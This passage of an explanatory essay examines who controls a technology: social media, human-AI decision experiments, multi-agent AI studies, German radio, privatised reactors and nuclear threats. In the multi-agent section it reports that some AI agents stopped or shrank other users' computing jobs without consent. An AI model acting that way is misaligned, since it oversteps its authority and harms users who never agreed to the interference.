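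Users disagree a good deal, which the averages don't show. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay for everyone to quit, so a student who could decide for her campus would please many users and annoy many others. These shares don't match the survey answers very well, in which 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without their platform. Taken literally, the payments also suggest that the average TikTok user would be happiest as one of the few people left on the app, which not everyone can be.

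Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused seem to like the apps better. Among Instagram users who declined, 39 per cent would prefer a world without Instagram. The researchers said they would run the campus-wide version only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45 per cent. Those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less, so doubt about the offer probably doesn't explain the result. But the study measured what students expected to prefer, and they might change their minds after four weeks on a campus without TikTok.

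Users might also move to another app together. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared a proposed American ban on TikTok with a single user's departure, and found that people valued other social apps substantially more if everyone left TikTok at once. Leaving together is therefore less painful than leaving alone, but people who do so may become trapped on the next app.

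### Choosing what the feed shows

Platform companies usually decide how to rank what users see, and many feeds favour whatever is likely to keep people clicking. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds, and the researchers compared the order of the items with a feed designed to maximise engagement. The young adults' ordering resembled the engagement feed less than a random order did. These users would evidently rank items differently if they had control, but they might not like the result, since people don't always end up wanting what they choose in advance.

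*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews about what participants wanted to see. When participants compared these feeds with a baseline feed, they preferred the interview-based feed 48 per cent of the time and the baseline 29 per cent, and were neutral 23 per cent of the time. Other participants specified their wishes by hand in a structured format, and their preference for the resulting feeds was too weak to distinguish from no preference.

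The difference between the two methods was modest but statistically significant. People who could set their own feed did little better than people who couldn't, unless an interview also helped them work out what to ask for. Even with the interview, more than a quarter preferred the feed they hadn't designed, and people who like a feed at first may not still like it after months of use.

### The last word over a machine

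*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI systems performed alone and together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person kept control by making the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Hedges' *g* measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By this measure, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, a medium-to-large effect, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Where people alone beat the AI, adding it raised performance by 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI alone beat people, letting people make the final decision lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

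Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which both patterns appeared even though the screen layout and the AI's accuracy stayed the same.

| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. In the hotel review task, people's accuracy rose by 14 percentage points when they had the AI's advice, and would have risen by another 4 if they had always followed it.

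Comparison with the better of the person and the AI is a strict test, because people deciding how much control to keep often don't know in advance which is better. Someone who faced both of Cabrera's tasks without knowing this would average about 80 per cent by keeping the final decision, against 73 per cent by always deferring to the AI and 68 per cent by ignoring it. Keeping the final decision was therefore a good policy overall, even though another policy would have scored higher on the hotel reviews. Two tasks prove little about the average case, however.

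The kind of task matters too. Combinations fell short of the better partner by 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, but came out 0.19 ahead when people created something, such as text or images. The lead in creative tasks could be chance, because it is based on only 34 results. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

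*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that this picture is too pessimistic. It reviews the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and finds that a typical experiment gave people a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When people had explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. When they had both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

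That fits the finding that people can make do with an incomplete target as long as they can see the results and correct the target. However, none of the experiments varied only feedback, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways too. Berger and colleagues call for trials that vary only feedback.

People may want some control over a machine even when that control doesn't improve the results. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers slightly. Limited control can therefore help people indirectly. An employee who would otherwise ignore a good forecasting program may accept it if she can adjust its forecasts slightly, and small adjustments can't make the forecasts much worse.

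These experiments are weaker evidence about current AI because the latest dates from mid-2023, and the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues used the same studies. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most reported benefits from combining people with AI, but the studies usually measured performance on short tasks rather than patient outcomes. A team can also beat an unaided doctor and still do worse than the AI alone. AI systems have become much more capable since 2023, so there are probably more tasks now on which they beat people. If giving people the final say still lowers accuracy on such tasks, it will do so on more of them than before.

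Accuracy is only part of the case for keeping the final decision. These experiments had a correct answer, and the AI had no reason to prefer a different one. They therefore test *e* in the model of a controller and a bystander, which is how good the controller is at reaching an aim, but not *q*, which is whether the aim is shared. A person who can't overrule an adviser with different aims could lose far more than the few points lost by overruling an honest adviser with better judgment. None of these experiments measured that possible loss.

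### An agent for each user

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, can now act for people who never meet. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested whether a group does better if each user has an agent or if one agent serves everyone. They ran 77 simulated scenarios in four settings:

- Researchers share a budget for computing that can't cover all their jobs.
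- Programmers need to get their fixes into a shared project before a deadline.
- Patients need urgent appointments at a clinic that is already full.
- Friends or colleagues use personal assistants to place a group order or make a booking.

Current models could handle every request in each setting, so that failures would come from coordination. The table gives results for two of the five models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, when agents could message each other. For the first two settings, the score is the share of the best achievable value. For the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving the patient they displaced with no appointment.

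| | One agent for everyone (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent each (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Programming deadline | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

In the experiment with personal assistants, one user in each group made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

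The teams failed in different ways. As the number of researchers sharing the budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents missed many urgent cases in which one agent had all the facts it needed to recognise the urgency. In the group orders, agents almost always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only about half to two-thirds of cases.

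Agents running OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher for the group. But the group score doesn't measure losses to individual users, and a user whose job was stopped by another agent would be unlikely to call the run a success.

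Separate agents did much better once they had rules for sharing. In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from any caller and to finish the booking before ending the call. The teams' scores rose to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and 92 per cent for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's, though only the teams received these extra instructions. With the shared budget, teams of four and eight also beat the single agent when an additional agent directed them and ranked jobs by value. In the group orders, blocking checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages helped most. With the block, 73 per cent of the orders that had gone wrong for Opus 5 came out right, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them without it.

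A user with her own agent has complete control over that agent but almost none over the shared budget, much like a student with her own TikTok account. Besides control, the single agent had the advantages of receiving every request directly and having no owner with interests of its own. A real one would have an owner, and how well it served everyone would depend on what that owner wanted. We also can't tell from the scores whether one person would gain by sending her own agent while everyone else relied on a shared one. If she would, people could end up with separate agents even though they would all do better sharing one. Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces often arise unplanned, so there may be nobody to appoint a lead or write the rules.

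## Radio and nuclear reactors before and after a change of control

Researchers can assign contraceptive vouchers at random, but not control of a national radio network or a nuclear power station. Sometimes, however, a transmitter or reactor passes from one controller to another and keeps working exactly as before. If its effects on people then change, the machine itself can't be the reason. These transfers are therefore the most direct historical test of whether it matters who controls a technology.

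The main difficulty is that other things usually change at the same time. A new government takes over the police along with the radio. A company may sell its worst plants, which might have improved under any owner. As in any natural experiment, a comparison with places or plants that the change didn't reach can't remove the effect of something else that affected one group more.

### German radio before and after January 1933

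From 1926 to 1928, German radio carried almost no politics because a regulation banned it. In 1929, the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against paying reparations for the First World War. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, campaigned against the proposal on the radio. It then kept broadcasting political news slanted in its favour and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. On 30 January 1933, Hitler became chancellor and took control of the radio. He had never spoken on it before, but he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

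In 1929 the German government began to use the control it already had over radio. It tightened that control in the second half of 1932 by putting the regional stations under the Interior Ministry. Control did not change hands until a few months later, in 1933, when Hitler's government inherited the centralised system.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated how this affected votes. They used the position and power of the transmitters, and the terrain around them, to calculate signal strength in each of more than 900 districts, and from that predicted what share of households would subscribe. Simply comparing people who bought radios with people who didn't would have been misleading, because the two groups differed. The researchers also adjusted for population, distance to the nearest city, occupations, religion and how each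 district had voted in 1924, because transmitters stood in or near big cities.

In 1928, when radio was still apolitical, reception had no significant association with the Nazi vote. Stronger reception was associated with a smaller rise in the Nazi vote in 1930 and a larger rise in 1933. Both results held whichever year's signal strengths the researchers used. A fixed difference between districts with good and poor reception is unlikely to explain both.

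| | September 1930 | March 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled political news | Weimar government | Hitler's government |
| Change in the Nazi vote per percentage point of households subscribing | −0.217 points | +0.128 points |
| Average predicted share of households subscribing | 18.76% | 22.83% |
| Total effect of radio (the two figures above multiplied) | −4.1 points | +2.9 points |
| Actual Nazi vote | 18.2% | 43.9% |
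| Estimated Nazi vote without radio | 22.3% | 41.0% |

The last row describes a country without radio listeners, but even the German district with the fewest subscriptions in 1931 had more than four per 100 households. The figures also depend on the method. When Adena and colleagues used data on actual subscriptions, the estimated effects were about 1.6 times as large for 1930 and twice as large for 1933.

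By March 1933 the Nazis had also suspended most civil liberties, arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings. These actions could explain why their vote rose across the country, but not why it rose more in districts with good radio reception, unless the Nazis used more violence and intimidation there, after adjusting for city size and the other factors.

Control of the radio shifted votes in the direction the controller wanted each time. But the Weimar government still failed to stop the Nazis, whose share of the vote rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 18.2 per cent in 1930 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932. By the estimate in the table, radio prevented about a fifth of the rise between 1928 and 1930.

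Hitler became chancellor while his opponents still controlled the radio, which contradicts the claim his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, made in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without it. Radio helped Hitler afterwards, accounting for roughly a quarter of the votes the party gained between November 1932 and March 1933. Adena and colleagues attribute 58 per cent of new party memberships in early 1933 to radio, which seems high because joining the ruling party also helped people's careers.

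The Weimar broadcasts were apparently more persuasive than the Nazi ones. If each subscription reached four voters, the message not to vote for extremists convinced about 37 per cent of the listeners who could still be won over in 1930, and the message to vote for the Nazis convinced about 10 per cent in 1933. Adena and colleagues warn against concluding much from this difference, because turning people against a party is easier than winning them over to one, the Nazi campaign lasted only five weeks, and it was aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

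### Where Nazi propaganda backfired

By the autumn of 1933 the Nazis had complete control of the radio, and antisemitic propaganda later became a large part of what they broadcast. To measure its effect, Adena and colleagues counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and the number of Jews deported from each city before 1942. Most of those early deportations followed denunciations by local people, so the number deported indicates how willing people were to inform on their neighbours.

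In the average city, a signal one standard deviation stronger (a typical difference between cities) was associated with 21 per cent more deportations and 22 per cent more letters. The propaganda achieved much of what the Nazis wanted and did terrible harm to people who had no say over it.

But the effect depended on the listeners. Some cities that had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century saw pogroms during the Black Death, when people blamed Jews for the plague, and others didn't. In those with a pogrom, the propaganda had about three times its average effect. In those without one, the same increase in signal strength went with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters, so a weaker signal there would have served the Nazis' aims better.

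Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the broadcasts were false thought worse of the regime and became harder to recruit for its other purposes. Some may have become more willing to hide Jews. This is plausible, but what happened in a city in 1349 is a very indirect measure of what its people believed in 1937. When the researchers used the 1924 vote for an extreme nationalist party as the measure instead, propaganda typically had no effect in the quarter of places where that vote was lowest, and it didn't clearly backfire there. So the evidence that propaganda failed on unsympathetic listeners is stronger than the evidence that it turned them against its message.

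The Nazis had full control of the transmitters but could not control how listeners interpreted the broadcasts. Bystanders can benefit when a controller fails, and the Nazis' failure may have saved lives in these cities.

### West German television in the East

During the Cold War, Western governments paid for radio broadcasts to communist countries because they expected uncensored news to weaken support for communism. Many scholars later thought West German television had this effect in East Germany. The two main channels made their programmes for West Germans, but the signals crossed the border, and some programmes covered East German politics in depth.

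Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested this with a natural experiment in *Opium for the Masses*. The channels' reach varied from place to place, though control of them didn't change hands. Hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district, in the south-east. Dresden was otherwise much like the rest of East Germany, and it had voted similarly in 1946, before television arrived. People could hardly move to get better reception, because the state controlled jobs and housing. On average, East Germans moved to another county about once every 64 years.

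The data come from an East German survey of about 3,500 people, most of them teenagers and young adults, in the winter of 1988–89. They filled in unmarked questionnaires and put them in a sealed urn. About 98 per cent of those outside Dresden watched West German television at least sometimes, compared with 32 per cent in Dresden. Since people chose whether to watch, Kern and Hainmueller compared districts rather than viewers and non-viewers:

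effect of watching = difference in average support between districts ÷ difference in the share who watched

If support were 0.14 points higher outside Dresden, for example, the effect of watching would be 0.14 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.21 points. This assumes that living in Dresden affected people's political views only through television.

The result was the opposite of what most scholars expected. After adjusting for age, sex and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller found that watching raised agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, an increase they put at 11 to 15 per cent. Viewers were also much more satisfied with how they could spend their free time. The researchers conclude that people watched mainly for entertainment, which made life under the regime easier to bear.

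Requests to emigrate show the same pattern. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district without reception averaged 6.0 new applications a year per 1,000 residents, while counties with at least some reception averaged 2.8. The comparison covers only 16 counties, but people risked their jobs by applying, so an application is stronger evidence of how they felt than an answer on a questionnaire.

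The East German leaders had also misjudged the effect of Western broadcasts. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, party youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials that pointed west. By the 1980s, local officials were asking the government to leave illegal satellite dishes alone. They reported that residents of the town of Weissenberg had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. In August 1988 the leadership legalised almost all private dishes. If Kern and Hainmueller are right, broadcasts that the leaders didn't control and had tried to stop had for years helped keep the public calm, as the leaders wanted.

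Other researchers have challenged this account. *Media's role in the making of a democrat* (Friehe, Müller and Neumeier, 2020) also used survey data, but found that East Germans with access to Western television were less loyal to the regime. The study also examined elections after reunification, when everyone could watch the same channels. An earlier version, *Media content's role in the making of a democrat* (2017), found that in Saxony, the state that includes Dresden, towns that had received Western television before 1990 gave far-right parties roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points less of the vote in the 1990s. These towns also gave fewer votes in 1990 and 1994 to a group of far-left parties that included the successor to East Germany's ruling party. *Can Television Reduce Xenophobia?* (Hornuf, Rieger and Hartmann, 2017) found less hostility to foreigners in areas that had received Western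 television.

The later votes don't rule out what Kern and Hainmueller found. Foreign television can make a dictatorship more bearable for people and still lead them to prefer democracy. The findings on loyalty do conflict, and young people's answers under a dictatorship are weak evidence for deciding between them.

The effect may also have depended on what was in the news. Gläßel and Martin (2019), in *Replication data for: Sometimes less is more*, combined weekly ratings of East German television with records of West German news coverage. In the weeks before the 1989 revolution, East German television censored news of the mass emigration, and viewers disapproved when they could see from Western reports that it was misleading them. Their disapproval doesn't mean that television brought the regime down. Kern argued that Western broadcasts did not help spur the revolution, as The Monkey Cage's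 *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reported.

It is therefore uncertain whether West German television strengthened the East German regime overall. Although it reached nearly everyone outside a few regions, and East Germans preferred it to their own television, there was little reason to be confident that it would turn them against their government.

### American reactors under new owners

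Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities ran American nuclear power stations. State regulators set the prices they could charge, based largely on the utilities' costs, so a long shutdown didn't necessarily hurt a utility much. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. These companies earned the market price for their electricity and nothing from a reactor while it was idle. At $40 per megawatt-hour, an idle 1,000-megawatt reactor loses almost $1 million in sales a day.

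Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that operating performance at the same reactors rose by 10 per cent after control changed, mainly because outages became shorter. In an earlier version of the study (2011), they valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year and estimated that it cut carbon dioxide emissions by almost 40 million metric tons a year.

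The $2.5 billion is what the electricity would sell for on the wholesale market, so it went first to the new owners, who wanted profit. It doesn't measure how much customers saved. The lower emissions benefited people everywhere, even if no buyer intended to cut them. For people living nearby, safety was more urgent.

At the time of the sales, some policymakers feared that companies seeking profit would ignore safety. Others expected these companies to manage the reactors better, because accidents and faults lead to costly shutdowns. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in several safety measures at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. Suppose that unplanned shutdowns fell from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight at the others. The estimated effect of the sale would be the difference between the two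 declines, or two fewer shutdowns a year.

Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, while the reactors generated more electricity. Her article for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), concludes more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved. Either way, the data did not show the conflict that people feared. An owner who loses money whenever a reactor stops wants to avoid most of the faults that the neighbours worry about.

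Severe accidents, however, are too rare for such data to reveal a change in risk. If the new owners had doubled each reactor's yearly chance of a severe accident from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the expected number of accidents at 50 reactors over ten years would have risen from 0.05 to 0.1, and there would most likely have been none in either case. An owner can't lose more than the company is worth, while an accident could cost the public far more. Owners may also take fewer precautions as their plants become less profitable. Hausman noted in 2014 that American reactors were ageing and that some might struggle to stay profitable.

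It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the change of owner. The sales coincided with the end of price regulation and put many reactors under a few large companies. By 2012, three companies controlled a third of the country's nuclear capacity. A company that runs many reactors can learn from all of them, whoever its shareholders are. The federal safety regulator also kept its authority over every reactor, so the results don't show what profit-seeking owners would have done without that oversight.

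Results from other countries suggest that private ownership isn't essential. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) describes Indian states that handed the management of their coal-fired power stations to separate companies but kept public ownership. Unplanned outages fell by 25 per cent. In Britain, where the government broke up and privatised its electricity company, costs fell by an estimated 5 per cent, partly because of a switch away from expensive domestic coal.

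### Changing an outcome and getting the intended one

The results of control can be compared with what would have happened under someone else and with what the controller wanted. The reactor owners did well on both comparisons, probably because their goal was so close to what a reactor does. A reactor that runs for more days produces more electricity to sell without anyone else having to change their mind.

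A government can choose every word its radio stations broadcast, but listeners decide whether to believe it, and then whether to vote or inform on a neighbour. If the audience is hostile, better transmitters can even lower the government's chance of success.

Outside events can also outweigh the influence that a technology gives whoever controls it. Under the Weimar government, German radio held down the Nazi vote, but an economic depression was driving voters to extremist parties, and Hitler eventually came to power by appointment rather than by popular vote. Radio's estimated effect on the Nazi vote was, if anything, larger under the Weimar government than under Hitler, yet the Weimar government still lost power.

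## Nuclear weapons and the demands of the states that own them

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs controlled the weapon's design, but the American government decided how to use it. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report, which recommended showing the bomb to observers from many countries, in a desert or on a barren island, before any attack on Japan. The committee warned that a surprise attack would make an international agreement on the weapon harder to reach and help start an arms race. Four senior scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later, in line with the advice of Oppenheimer's group.

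From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the bomb. Bernard Baruch, who advised President Truman on nuclear issues, believed that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it," according to *Roundtable XI-15*, a debate among political scientists (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020). In 1946 he presented an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. By the end of 1949 communist governments ruled most of Eastern Europe, Soviet forces had blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, and the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. Truman suggested in his memoirs that a threat to drop the bomb had made Soviet troops leave Iran in 1946, but he never made such a threat, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017).

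Its nuclear monopoly did not bring the United States the postwar settlement it wanted. This was a limited test of what the weapons could achieve, because the country had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and seldom tried to bargain with them. The United States also got some of what it wanted, since West Berlin held out and the Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe.

### Preventing an act and forcing one

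The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from doing something, and compellence, a threat meant to make someone do what they otherwise wouldn't. A nuclear arsenal can deter well but compel poorly. Pakistan's nuclear weapons discourage India from major attacks on the Pakistani heartland, as Perkovich notes, but they haven't won Pakistan any concessions over Kashmir.

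Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* that people who want the United States to have a larger arsenal than its rivals mistakenly treat weapons meant to prevent a catastrophe as tools for extracting concessions.

Some crises are hard to classify as either compellence or deterrence. In October 1962 the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. That was compellence if the starting point was a Cuba with missiles, but it looks more like deterrence if the starting point was a few months earlier, before they arrived. The Soviet Union also gained from the crisis, because the United States agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey and gave assurances about Cuba's government. In the debate that Trager and colleagues published, Kyle Beardsley points out that a historian could reasonably call the Soviet Union the successful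 challenger.

### Two hundred threats

In *Standoffs* (2017), Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help states use threats to get what they demand. They used a database of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which at least one state demanded a change and threatened force if it didn't get it. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force. In a separate analysis, which Perkovich describes, they examined 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, whether or not anyone had made a threat.

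| | With the nuclear advantage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded, by whether the challenger had nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Threats that succeeded, by whether only the challenger had them | 16% | 33% |
| Territorial disputes in which the state won concessions | 35% | 36% |

After Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for conventional military power, the stakes and other factors, the predicted success rates for threats were 29 per cent with nuclear weapons and 41 per cent without. That difference could easily be chance, so the figures don't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Sechser and Fuhrmann also found no advantage for larger arsenals, or for nuclear states when they used a looser definition of success.

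Threats by nuclear states succeeded only ten times, in seven crises. Three of those successes came from a single event in 1994, when the United States, Britain and France made the Bosnian Serbs withdraw heavy artillery from Sarajevo. The study's list of threats by nuclear states includes none by the United States before 1961, so it provides almost no direct evidence about the American nuclear monopoly.

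A state may also get what it wants after its threat fails. Iraq ignored the demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and Argentina ignored Britain's demand to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, but both lost the territory in the wars that followed, which the nuclear states won with conventional weapons. Iran released its American hostages in 1981, though not because of American threats. The study measures how often threats succeed without the use of force, not how often nuclear states eventually get what they want.

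### Too destructive to threaten with

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat works only if the target believes the challenger would carry it out. Suppose a disputed province is worth 10 units to a nuclear state, and a nuclear attack would do that state 50 units of harm through sanctions, lost allies and neighbours who build bombs of their own. Even if the attack won the province, the state would be 40 units worse off than if it had dropped the demand. The target can therefore refuse with some confidence. If the state could instead seize the province with tanks and suffer only 5 units of harm, the target should take the threat of invasion seriously, but nuclear weapons would add nothing to that threat.

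A state's nuclear threat is more believable when its survival is at stake. If it would lose 100 from an invasion but only 50 from using nuclear weapons to stop it, using them makes sense, so the invader has reason to believe the threat. A threat to use the same weapon can therefore be credible in defence but not in attack. Nuclear weapons are also bad at many of the tasks involved in compellence, which means forcing an opponent to do something. They can destroy a city, but they can't free hostages or find a terrorist, and using them on a disputed province could ruin it.

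This argument depends largely on how much a nuclear attack would harm the attacker. Nina Tannenwald, another contributor to the debate, argues that the explanation rests mainly on the norm against using nuclear weapons first. In their reply, Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that threats could become more effective if that norm weakened. They also expect nuclear threats to be more believable when the state making them has weak conventional forces or when its survival is in danger. The low success rate up to 2001 therefore depended partly on how other countries would have reacted to a nuclear attack, which can change.

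### Do larger arsenals win crises?

Schelling suggested that a state that cannot credibly threaten a deliberate nuclear attack can instead let a crisis become more dangerous, for example by putting its forces on alert, until the other side finds the risk of an accidental war too high. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2013) builds on this idea. He argues that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk.

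Suppose winning a crisis is worth 10 to each of two states, and a nuclear war would cost A 200 and B 500. If *p* is the risk of war, holding out is worthwhile for A as long as

10(1 − *p*) > 200*p*

State A will accept a risk of up to about 4.8 per cent and state B only about 2 per cent, so B backs down first as the danger rises. If the losses were instead 5,000 for A and 6,000 for B, the limits would be 0.20 and 0.17 per cent. A would still have an advantage, but it is hard to imagine leaders measuring risk that finely. Kroenig thinks extra weapons still matter once each side can destroy everything the other values, but his critics disagree.

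In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, Kroenig (2013) draws on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. He found that states with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals 53 per cent of the time, and states with the smaller one 15 per cent. The figures don't add up to 100 because often neither side got what it wanted.

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, object that in many of the crises in Kroenig's data, neither state tried to compel the other to do anything. In 1964, for instance, the United States helped Belgian paratroopers rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union condemned the operation. This appears in the data as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviets.

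Sechser and Fuhrmann also object that Kroenig ignores allies. For the Berlin crisis of 1961, he compares the Soviet arsenal separately with the smaller British and French arsenals, so the Soviet success supports his theory that a larger arsenal helps. But the American arsenal also protected Britain and France. When Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for alliances, the advantage of a larger arsenal disappeared. Kroenig replies that allies don't always act as one side. In the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw after they invaded Egypt. He also reports that his main result holds when he leaves out states with a nuclear-armed protector.

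Kroenig has the better argument about Suez, but his 20 crises involve few countries. According to a list of them that Sechser and Fuhrmann published, the side with the larger arsenal won ten, and the United States was a winner in seven of those. It also had the world's largest economy and many allies. Kroenig takes account of conventional military strength, but with so few crises it is very hard to separate the effect of the United States' large arsenal from the effects of its other advantages.

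Kroenig also distrusts the data on compellent threats. He points out that neither conventional power nor the stakes reliably predicted success in Sechser and Fuhrmann's main analysis, and that in some of their other analyses, weaker states did better than stronger ones. He concludes that something must be wrong with the database. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that researchers shouldn't throw out data because the results are surprising, and that modern theories of bargaining don't predict that stronger states will succeed more often.

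### When equal success rates hide unequal power

Their answer about bargaining is right, but it creates a problem for their conclusion. A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva explains why with two imaginary disputes over territory. In one, a strong challenger would win 80 per cent of the territory in a war, and in the other, a weak challenger would win 20 per cent. Neither challenger knows how much extra territory its opponent would give up to avoid fighting, but 10 per cent and 1 per cent are equally likely.

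The strong challenger could safely ask for 81 per cent and the weak one for 21 per cent. Suppose both gamble on a larger demand and go to war if the opponent refuses.

| | Strong challenger | Weak challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Share it demands | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that the opponent agrees | 50% | 50% |
| Share it wins in a war if the opponent refuses | 80% | 20% |
| Average share it ends up with | 85% | 25% |

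Both challengers' threats succeed half the time, but the strong one ends up with more than three times as much territory. A researcher who recorded only whether threats succeeded would conclude that strength made no difference. This is a selection effect, because challengers choose which demands to make, and strong challengers choose harder ones. American threats may fail often because the United States is rich and secure enough to risk a refusal.

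Sechser and Fuhrmann found that 51 per cent of demands by nuclear states concerned territory or leadership, which they treat as high stakes, compared with 72 per cent of demands by other states. They found no advantage for nuclear states in either high-stakes or low-stakes demands. Many of the nuclear states' failed demands would also have required little sacrifice from the target, such as the American demand in 1968 that North Korea release the crew of the spy ship *Pueblo*.

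These checks make the selection explanation less likely but don't rule it out. Both demands in the example concern territory, so both would count as high stakes, although one is three times the size of the other. The small demands that failed are better evidence. A direct test would compare how much each state ended up with, but the Duck of Minerva writer points out that nobody has a good measure of that.

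Beardsley also argues that states choose whether to build nuclear weapons, and those that do may be unusually ambitious or have a record of failing to get their way, so their threats might have failed even more often without the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that China and North Korea seem to have built nuclear weapons mainly because they feared nuclear threats from other states. They also examined disputes in which a state acquired nuclear weapons partway through, which makes it easier to see whether its opponent then gave way.

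### Threats that targets did not expect

In Sechser and Fuhrmann's database, most threats by nuclear states involved no hint of using nuclear weapons. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) covers only demands that a state backed with a nuclear threat, and distinguishes those the target could anticipate from those that surprised it.

A target that expects a nuclear threat can give in early or avoid the confrontation. Targets that don't back down are usually strong or care a great deal about the issue, so the size of the challenger's arsenal doesn't predict who will win. The outcome depends on what each side then does to show its determination. A target that doesn't expect a nuclear threat has had no such chance to back down, so a much larger arsenal should help the challenger. Japan, for example, didn't know that the United States had atomic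 bombs until Hiroshima.

In their 2024 draft, Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb*, found only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded:

- After Hiroshima, the United States threatened Japan with more atomic attacks unless it surrendered.
- In 1962 the United States raised its nuclear alert level and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba. Soviet leaders had expected to install them undetected, so this threat was partly a surprise.
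- In 1969 the Soviet Union let China learn that it was considering a strike on Chinese nuclear sites, and China returned to talks about their border. An earlier, vaguer Soviet threat that year had failed.

The 30 per cent success rate measures something different from the 20 per cent in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study. It is also based on only ten cases, so reclassifying one would change it by ten percentage points. Two of the ten barely qualify as nuclear threats. In one, President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert in 1969, hoping that the Soviet Union would push North Vietnam towards peace, but the Soviet leaders didn't know what the alert was for. Without the two doubtful cases, the rate is three in eight.

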